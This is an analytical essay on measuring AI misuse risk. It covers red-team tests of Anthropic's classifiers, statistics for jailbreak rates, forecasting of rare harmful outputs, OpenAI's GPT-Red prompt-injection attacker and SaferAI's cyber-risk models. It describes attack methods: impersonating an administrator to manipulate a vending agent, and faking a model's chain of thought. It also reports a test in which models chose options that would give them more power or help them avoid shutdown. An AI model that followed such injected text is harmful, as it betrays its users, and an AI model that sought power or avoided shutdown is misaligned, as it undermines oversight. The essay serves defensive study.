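*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard as two filters, both language models trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. One checks what the user types. The other checks the answer as the main model produces it, and stops the answer once it looks likely to be harmful.

The researchers started from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. In their example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. Another language model used the rules to write thousands of sample requests and answers. The researchers then had these translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaking methods, and trained the filters on the results.

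The rules are broad enough to cover requests that nobody has thought of. But whether the filters detect such a request when a user has disguised it depends on how far they can generalise from the disguises in their training data.

### Two tests

For the first test, Anthropic recruited people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of the second test, a public demonstration in February 2025.

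| | Invited programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Criterion for a full break | One method that gets detailed answers to all ten | One method that gets detailed answers to all eight |
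| Result | No full break in 113 reports | One full break and one borderline case |

Nine reports from the first test had answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six even with all their reports combined.

One report seemed to contain a full break. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the output filter, which let a short stretch of text through after the filter had flagged it. They don't count this as a failure of the filters, which is fair if the aim is to measure the filters. But the break would have been just as useful to an attacker, and it came from a part of the system that the test was not designed to examine.

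The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent when the model had no filters.

In the public demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on every question. A second entrant's method came close but needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

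Entrants in the second test therefore found what those in the first had missed, in roughly as many hours. It's hard to say why. The demonstration probably used filters closer to the improved version than to the cautious prototype, and there were fewer questions to answer. Entrants could also see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Or the 183 people in the first test may not have included the right ones.

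*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's newer, more efficient version of the filters, intended for everyday use. It includes probes, which are small classifiers run on a model's internal activity. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the research organisation FAR.AI and people recruited through HackerOne attacked various versions of it. Hours spent attacking the earlier filters are only indirect evidence about the newer ones, because a method that failed against the old filters might work against the new ones.

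### What counts as a break

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set universal jailbreaks as the target. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues chose the target because they were mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need help with nearly every step of making a weapon and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If ten steps were needed and partial answers were useless, the attacker would get all the necessary help only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰).

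That calculation assumes the steps are equally hard and independent, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their test, the easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in four. An attacker can also try again after a failure. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, and his chance of getting it in this model is 60 per cent. A complete novice almost always needs a universal jailbreak to cause harm, but Willison's objection holds for anyone who already knows most of the process.

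### The rule of three

When a test has produced no failures, statisticians often use the rule of three to work out how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all come to nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. We then look for the value of p that would make such a clean record happen only 5 per cent of the time:

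(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts without a success, for example, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that the next one succeeds is about 1 per cent. The same calculation gave the limit of 0.003 a year after a thousand clean reactor-years.

To apply the rule to Anthropic's first test, we have to decide what counts as an attempt. If each active participant counts as one attempt, the upper limit is 3/183, or 1.6 per cent per person. If each hour counts as one, the upper limit is 3/4,720, or about one full break in every 1,600 hours.

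The public demonstration was consistent with both limits the rule gave. It had one full break among 339 participants (0.3 per cent), or one in about 3,700 hours.

But the company needs to know whether anybody at all will get through, since one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it. If each of 339 people has a 1.6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.016)³³⁹ ≈ 99.6 per cent

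The failure of 183 people to break the filters was therefore equally compatible with a near certainty that a group of 339 would break them and with almost no chance of it.

Suppose a company expects N attackers and wants a test large enough to make it 95 per cent confident that there is at most a 5 per cent chance of any of them succeeding. The limit of 3/n per person, multiplied by N, must then be no more than 0.05, so the company needs about 60 testers for every attacker. For a thousand attackers, it would need 60,000 testers. Even that many would be enough only if the testers were independent of one another and just like the attackers.

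### Testers who learn and attackers who differ

Red-team attempts are not independent, partly because people copy each other. Many participants will have started with well-known methods, and the fiftieth person to try one adds very little information. If the 183 participants had tried only 20 substantially different approaches between them (an invented figure), 20 would be a more reasonable value for n, and the upper limit would rise from 1.6 to 15 per cent.

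People also learn from their own failures, so their chances improve with practice. The demonstration provides a small check on this. If the chance of success is assumed to be the same every day, five days without anyone answering all eight questions gives an upper limit of 0.6 successes a day, or 1.2 over the last two days. Four entrants succeeded in those two days. Some of the excess may reflect extra effort, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But anyone who had stopped the test on the fifth evening would have calculated a limit that was too low. Fuzzers that learn during a campaign caused the same problem for estimates of undiscovered bugs.

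The rule also requires the testers to be a random sample of the people who will attack later, so independence alone would not be enough. Anthropic chose its 405 invitees from 800 applicants, partly for their experience and partly for their "demonstrated ethical judgment". This was sensible, but it selected against the people the filters are meant to stop. Participants could also collect their money once their answers had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. A government might keep a team working for years, and automated red teams can make far more attempts than people can.

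Other differences make the tests harder on the filters than real use would be. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built and which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would have to test an answer to learn whether it was right, which could take weeks in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix weaknesses as it finds them.

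These advantages probably matter a good deal against amateurs. They matter less against someone who can practise on a similar system elsewhere, and we can't quantify them to correct the 1.6 per cent. Other research in 2025 found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many of those that had passed tests with fixed sets of attacks. This is a reason to give the 4.4 per cent from Anthropic's machine-written attempts less weight than the demonstration, even though 10,000 attempts sounds like a much larger test.

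The American military had a similar experience in 2002 with Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost $250 million. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, recounts how Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, struck first with a mass of missiles, some launched from commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. He sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes. The organisers refloated the ships, forbade him to fire at certain aircraft and made him place his air defences in the open. When he complained, the general in charge told him that the enemy "would never have done what you did". The military's own report later admitted that the organisers had ended up scripting the outcome. Critics reply that Van Riper won because of faults in the simulation. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval matters, describes two: operators had turned off the model of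 the ships' defences because it kept shooting at airliners, and the computer had placed the ships much too close to the shore. In his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper says that a fault stopped the ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but that a recount without those hits spared only one ship. That doesn't answer the point about the ships' positions. Anthropic's participants similarly exploited the grading, which Sharma and colleagues think accounted for many of the high scores. So when organisers attribute a red team's success to a flaw in the test, they may be right, or they may be dismissing an attack because it wasn't in their plans.

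### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no attempt succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring how close each attempt came to success.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sending the request many times. When the harmful answer is a particular sentence, they can also calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word in it.

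Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests will tend to contain more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values grow in a regular way. They convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail approaches a simple form:

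ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to much rarer requests. Along this line, if the highest probability is 1 in 10ᵏ, k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of getting a harmful answer (k = 8), and the most dangerous request in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (k = 6). Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies k by 0.75.

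| Number of requests | k | Forecast for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen only refusals. With the forecast, the developer can see that the model may be much less safe when it receives a million requests.

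The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

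The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a large factor often meant a small absolute difference. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

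Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misbehaviour by the model itself. They gave a model different instructions about its role, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power or help it avoid being shut down. They then forecast the highest probability of choosing that option that any set of instructions would produce. When none of the test instructions had made the model more likely than not to choose it, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations.

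These results depend on the later requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool, but they say real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. They checked forecasts only for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but that is hard to verify in advance.

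Suppose that one request in a million uses a new kind of jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 typical requests has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no example of it. If it contains none, the ten highest scores will all belong to ordinary requests, and the line through them may give an excellent forecast for such requests. But among 100 million real requests, we would expect about 100 to use the new method and about 50 of those to get harmful answers. As with the Good-Turing estimate, we can't use good data on one population of attempts to predict how soon a different one will arrive.

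Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while a model is in use, based on users' actual requests. A developer could then notice the highest probabilities of a harmful answer rising and act before one appears. This would help most against attackers who gradually improve their methods on the developer's own system. An attacker who has perfected a method on another model may produce no near misses for the developer to measure.

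## GPT-Red: an AI system built to find new attacks

Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover only requests like those in the test. To learn about other kinds of attack, a developer needs a person or an AI system to come up with them. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a language model trained to find new attacks. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), came with a technical paper of the same name by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026).

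GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI system reads during a task. For example, an assistant summarising a web page may come across an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger's server, and the attack succeeds if the assistant follows it.

### Training by repeated play

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, by having it attack a group of defending models that were also learning. In each round, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, while GPT-Red pursues a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory. GPT-Red can usually alter one thing that the defender will read. It tests drafts of the change on the defender, sees the responses, and submits a final version.

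GPT-Red earns a reward if the final version of its attack works and changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so GPT-Red has to look for new attacks once the defenders have learned to resist the old ones.

With a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. The researchers got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), an academic forerunner, had reported that this sort of training made attacks about 18 per cent more diverse on one measure. OpenAI worked on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

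In the main test, GPT-Red attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios from a 2025 competition for human red-teamers. It succeeded in 84 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Practice on the target explains part of this gap. Without practice, ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans, and much better when it could try its attacks on the target first. The organisers had also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so the test measured how well GPT-Red could carry out attacks of a given kind, not whether it would come up with a new kind. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

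GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. According to the company's own figures, including some that it gave to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, the new model is much harder to attack. How much harder depends on the attacks:

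| Attacks | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes to the model as a user | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% (over 90% against GPT-5) |
| Hard attacks, sets of tasks and a whole field of work kept out of the training | From 11% to just under 50% |
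| The human competitors' old attacks | None |

The fourth row is the most relevant to attack scenarios missing from the list, because it comes closest to testing attacks that were new to GPT-5.6. Its figure probably overstates the danger from a typical new attack, since the researchers picked attacks that had worked on earlier models and their automatic grading made some mistakes. But it is at least 200 times the figure in the first row. The last row is weak evidence, because people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

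### Three meanings of "new"

OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found a type of attack they had not seen before. In this attack, called a "fake chain of thought", the attacker's text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions.

After the article appeared, a team unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that it had devised a very similar attack at around the same time. The attack was part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and added an acknowledgement to its paper.

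People call an attack new when it is missing from the defender's list, when the defender doesn't know about it, or when nobody does. An attack can be new in one of these senses but not another. Similarly, a nuclear plant with no earthquake analysis has left earthquakes off its list, even though its operators know about them. Criminals may have been selling each other an attack for years before the company it threatens hears of it.

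OpenAI's researchers say the fake chain of thought was unknown to the company, but nobody can establish that no one else knew of it. OpenAI compared the date it discovered the attack with the date the other team first mentioned it publicly, and that team must have found it some time before writing about it. Anyone who had found it earlier and meant to use it would have kept quiet.

For a risk estimate, the likelihood that attackers will find the attack matters more than who found it first. The outside team's discovery is useful evidence of that likelihood because it shows that people could find the attack without GPT-Red.

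When two searches overlap, we can also estimate how many kinds of attack both have missed. Suppose GPT-Red finds 40 kinds and an independent team finds 10, including 8 that GPT-Red also found. By the same reasoning as for the planted flaws in DARPA's contest, we estimate that there are 40 ÷ (8/10) = 50 kinds in total. The two lists together contain 42, so 8 are still missing. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same attacks, which is likely when a language model is trained on human writing that the team has also read much of.

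### Original ideas and new combinations

Si and colleagues ran two experiments on whether language models can produce original ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas but slightly less feasible.

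For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out ideas assigned to them at random, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

| Measure | AI-written ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

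The AI-written ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score went from 4.83 to 4.78. The human ideas now scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. So an idea that looks new and promising on paper may turn out to be neither, and experts can't reliably tell in advance.

This is a good reason to distrust a list of attacks that a language model has only proposed, but a weaker reason to doubt GPT-Red, which tries its attacks and revises them after each failure. The system in the 2024 experiment generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic and picked the best by comparing them with each other, but it never received results from testing any of them. A model can test a prompt injection in a single run, while testing a research idea can take a person months.

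Some people doubt that originating an idea differs sharply from recombining old ones. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the view that an idea is only ever "a new combination of old elements". The fake chain of thought fits this description. Fraudsters have long impersonated trusted sources, and GPT-Red extended the technique to impersonating the target's own reasoning.

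Combining known techniques is enough to produce attack paths that are not on anybody's list. In 2026 Anthropic took 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Anthropic recorded 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques. There are about 111 million possible sequences of three different techniques from that set (482 × 481 × 480). Most would make no sense as attacks, but no analyst could go through them all to find the ones that do.

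The most dangerous operation in Anthropic's data, a state-sponsored spying campaign, used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded the catalogue does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. Matching actions to a catalogue can't show how many new techniques there were, because it only produces entries already in the catalogue.

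Automated systems already recombine known attacks quickly. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a system from the security firm Dreadnode that made 674 attacks on a mid-sized model from 2025 in about three hours, with a success rate of 85 per cent. The system chose from known methods and known ways of disguising a request. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on it, thinks skilled people are still better at finding novel chains of exploits and at attacking new kinds of system with little history of attacks. This is an informed opinion, as nobody has formally compared his system with experts. OpenAI likewise says that people still find attacks GPT-Red misses, and GPT-Red is weak at attacks that require a conversation with the target.

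People and models may therefore do better together than either would alone. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that models' output can differ systematically from people's even when it reads well. If the same is true of attacks, a red team of only models will tend to miss the same attacks however long it runs. OpenAI partly allows for this by asking GPT-Red for all the variations on attacks that people have invented.

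### What Google saw attackers doing

GPT-Red belongs to a defender, while the best recent evidence on attackers is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November. It draws on break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated, tracking of known groups, and data from Google's services.

Google's analysts found attackers using AI agents for whole stages of an intrusion. In one case, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the agents needed no human. When the makers of a popular web application announced a security fix, the agents compared the code before and after the fix, identified the flaw it had removed, wrote an attack and launched it against sites that had not yet installed the fix. Google said it had not seen attackers automate the whole process before.

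The attackers used new automation but mostly broke in by old methods. Google said "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen passwords and unpatched software. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* gives Google's explanation that a model studying a published fix has a small set of documents to work from, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

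Speed alone can make a listed risk much larger. Suppose a company installs fixes ten days after they come out. When attackers needed 30 days to turn a fix into an attack, the company was safe from such attacks. If they now need one day, it is exposed for nine days each time a fix comes out, although "unpatched software" was on its list all along. In the terms Benjamin and colleagues used for rockets, the risk is underappreciated, not unknown. Some real attacks already come quickly. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports figures from CrowdStrike, a security company, for flaws with public demonstration code. In the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the attacks it observed on such flaws came within 48 hours of the code's release.

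There are also signs of more attacks on unknown flaws. According to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, attackers exploited an average of 8 previously unknown flaws a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, before a jump to 22 in August. If these attacks were independent and averaged 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they aren't independent, because one group can exploit several flaws in a single campaign. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws were found with AI, though Google reported one earlier in the year that criminals had found with a language model. The Next Web explained that ordinary scanners miss that flaw.

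Google can only report attacks that somebody detected. Its analysts noted that current AI tools give up stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces, so crude, fast attacks on known flaws are probably over-represented in what they saw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the analysts expect this to change, with sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks arriving within three to six months.

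### Longer lists and stronger searchers

A more capable model helps defenders add to their list of attacks, but it also helps attackers find those still missing. To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose a system has 100 weaknesses. With an older model, defenders find 80 per cent of them and attackers find 50 per cent. With a newer one, the figures are 95 and 90 per cent. If the two searches are independent and the defenders repair everything they find, attackers using the older model are left with 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 weaknesses. The second column shows what happens if only half of the repairs reach the system's users.

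| Who has the newer model | Weaknesses open to attackers, all repairs installed | Half of repairs installed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 30 |
| Attackers only | 18 | 54 |
| Both sides | 4.5 | 47 |

When both sides get the newer model, the number of weaknesses that attackers can find and defenders have missed falls from 10 to 4.5 in both columns. But if half of the repairs are never installed, the total that attackers can exploit rises from 30 to 47, because attackers also find more of the weaknesses that defenders already know about. A better search can therefore leave fewer weaknesses off the list while the overall risk grows.

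OpenAI's position is closer to the first column. It can search a model privately before release and then repair it for every user at once. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it had also spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, and would continue automated red teaming after release. Google's cases are closer to the second column, since thousands of organisations have to install each fix, and attackers can use a published fix to work out where to look.

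OpenAI's results show that both effects can be large. Against GPT-5.1, the stronger searcher raised the share of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 84 per cent, so anyone who had judged that model by the human competition would have badly underestimated what could be found. After GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, under 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attempts in the same kind of scenario succeeded. (OpenAI counted scenarios in one case and attempts in the other, so the two changes are not exactly comparable.)

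The second result favours the defenders partly because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. During the repeated play, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the defenders learned to resist its current approach, and the attacker then switched to another. The figure of under 4 per cent may be a dip of this kind. OpenAI could test this by training a new attacker, built on a stronger model, against GPT-5.6 and counting the kinds of attack it finds that GPT-Red missed.

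## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

A search like GPT-Red's finds new attacks, but a regulator, or a company deciding whether to release a model, also wants to know how much harm attackers are likely to do with it. In December 2025 the AI risk management organisation SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts to calculate this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyber attack and estimates the yearly losses from each in dollars, with and without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method.

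The method is a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that models an attacker's actions instead of equipment failures. Nearly every step leaves some of the risk out of the estimate, usually for a good practical reason.

### From 560 combinations to nine

The researchers define an attack by its actor, target and type, and take the options for each mainly from existing lists. The actors come from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure. For the types of attack, they started from a study of real cases in which attackers had tried to use AI. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations.

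Even the full list of 560 is incomplete. The researchers measure only economic harm, so they don't count deaths in a blackout as deaths. Because it combines existing categories, the list also favours existing attacks. The methodology paper mentions a scenario, suggested by experts, in which an AI agent attacks self-driving cars with AI worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. RAND's scale describes operations by people. An analyst could still file the worms under "malware" and the cars under "transport", but the estimate for that category would not account for this attack, just as the flood was left out of the estimate for the invented nuclear plant.

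The researchers then applied four rules. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, and dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

| Attackers | Target | Attack | A past example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (OC1) | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering an invoice | A man who diverted $470,000 of invoices |
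| One to three criminals (OC2) | Organisations holding a lot of data | Theft of data with bought passwords, then extortion | The breach at Vastaamo, a therapy provider |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Campaigns by the group Hive0145 |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Banks, shops, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | The attack on VoIP.ms in 2021 |
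| About ten professionals (OC3) | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays | LockBit |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Large firms | Ransomware | Cl0p |
| Leading state-level institutions (OC4) | A regional electricity company | Sabotage | Industroyer2, used in Ukraine in 2022 |
| Leading state-level institutions (OC4) | A large electricity company | Sabotage | Industroyer2 |
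| The most capable states (OC5) | A weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | The "Cloud Hopper" campaigns |

The rule favouring attacks that were common in the past does the most to keep new ones off the list. An attack that AI makes possible for the first time has no history, so it ranks last under this rule. The rule was reasonable because the researchers needed past data to estimate how much harm each attack does without AI. But every scenario they kept has a precedent, as the last column shows.

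The realism rule has a similar effect. Their example of an unrealistic scenario is a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, which hobbyists generally can't do at present. Yet helping unskilled people do what they couldn't do before is one of the main ways AI might add to the risk. Murray and colleagues recognise that if amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an analyst would have to estimate absolute numbers from scratch.

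The methodology paper recommends also looking for scenarios that were impossible before AI, but the cyber report's four rules don't include this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was biased towards historically common attacks. They think this may be justified over the next 12 months, because novel scenarios "likely represent a fairly small part of the risk universe". Google found that attackers in 2026 still relied mostly on stolen passwords and unpatched software, which supports their view about the number of attacks. It is weaker evidence about losses, because a few unfamiliar attacks can cause most of the damage.

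The other two rules mostly remove familiar risks. For example, if ransomware attacks on hospitals, schools and law firms are very similar, an analyst might model only the attacks on hospitals. The analyst would then have to scale up the result to cover losses at schools and law firms. A study of uplift can also leave out attacks that AI doesn't make worse, but an estimate of total risk should include them.

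### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 25 per cent, the attempts per group and the chance of success by 20 per cent each, and the damage per success by 10 per cent, the expected loss nearly doubles, to $396 million.

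The researchers estimate each attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to classify the activity of its banned accounts. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are aims such as getting into a network, moving from one machine to another or taking data out. Each tactic has "techniques", the methods that attackers use to achieve it. For each scenario, the researchers choose the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, then multiply together each one's chance of succeeding if the previous step has succeeded.

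They decided against attack trees, which set out many alternative paths, because a tree describes one particular network and needs too many estimates. Instead, they often ask experts only how likely an attacker is to achieve a tactic by any method, so the experts can allow for methods that nobody has named. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that breaking a step down further "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that a broader judgement might have covered. The broader judgement covers them only if the experts think beyond the familiar methods.

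Where the researchers split a tactic into techniques, they count only the techniques they name. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by phishing, which works 10 per cent of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20 per cent of the time. If he can try both independently, his chance of getting in is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent

Modellers normally add a "leak" term for paths that are not in the model. It is a catch-all category for a single step. With a leak of 5 per cent, the chance of getting in becomes

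1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 31.6 per cent

That is a small change for one step, but an attack has several. With three steps like this one, the chance of success rises from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent, a relative increase of 44 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important and do not claim to have included every path, but they set the term to zero for simplicity.

An attacker may also be able to skip a step. If an AI system finds a way to skip one that stops half of all attackers, its real chance of success is twice the modelled one, however well the experts judged each step. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Murray, (2026) point out that frameworks like ATT&CK were designed for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own. The 14 broad aims would probably fit an AI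 attacker too, since it still has to get into a network before it can steal anything from it, but the particular chain chosen for each scenario is less likely to fit.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The researchers first estimated the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using police reports, case studies and data from security companies. They then asked experts to estimate how much AI changes each factor, because no data connect an AI model's test results to its usefulness in real attacks.

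The researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has a similar number of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked a few from each benchmark. For each of these tasks, an expert assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and estimated the value of a factor if attackers had full use of that model. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

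One scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

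If the benchmarks don't test an ability, the estimates can include it only through the experts' guesses. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people), although phishing depends on it. When discussing ransomware, the experts were very unsure whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

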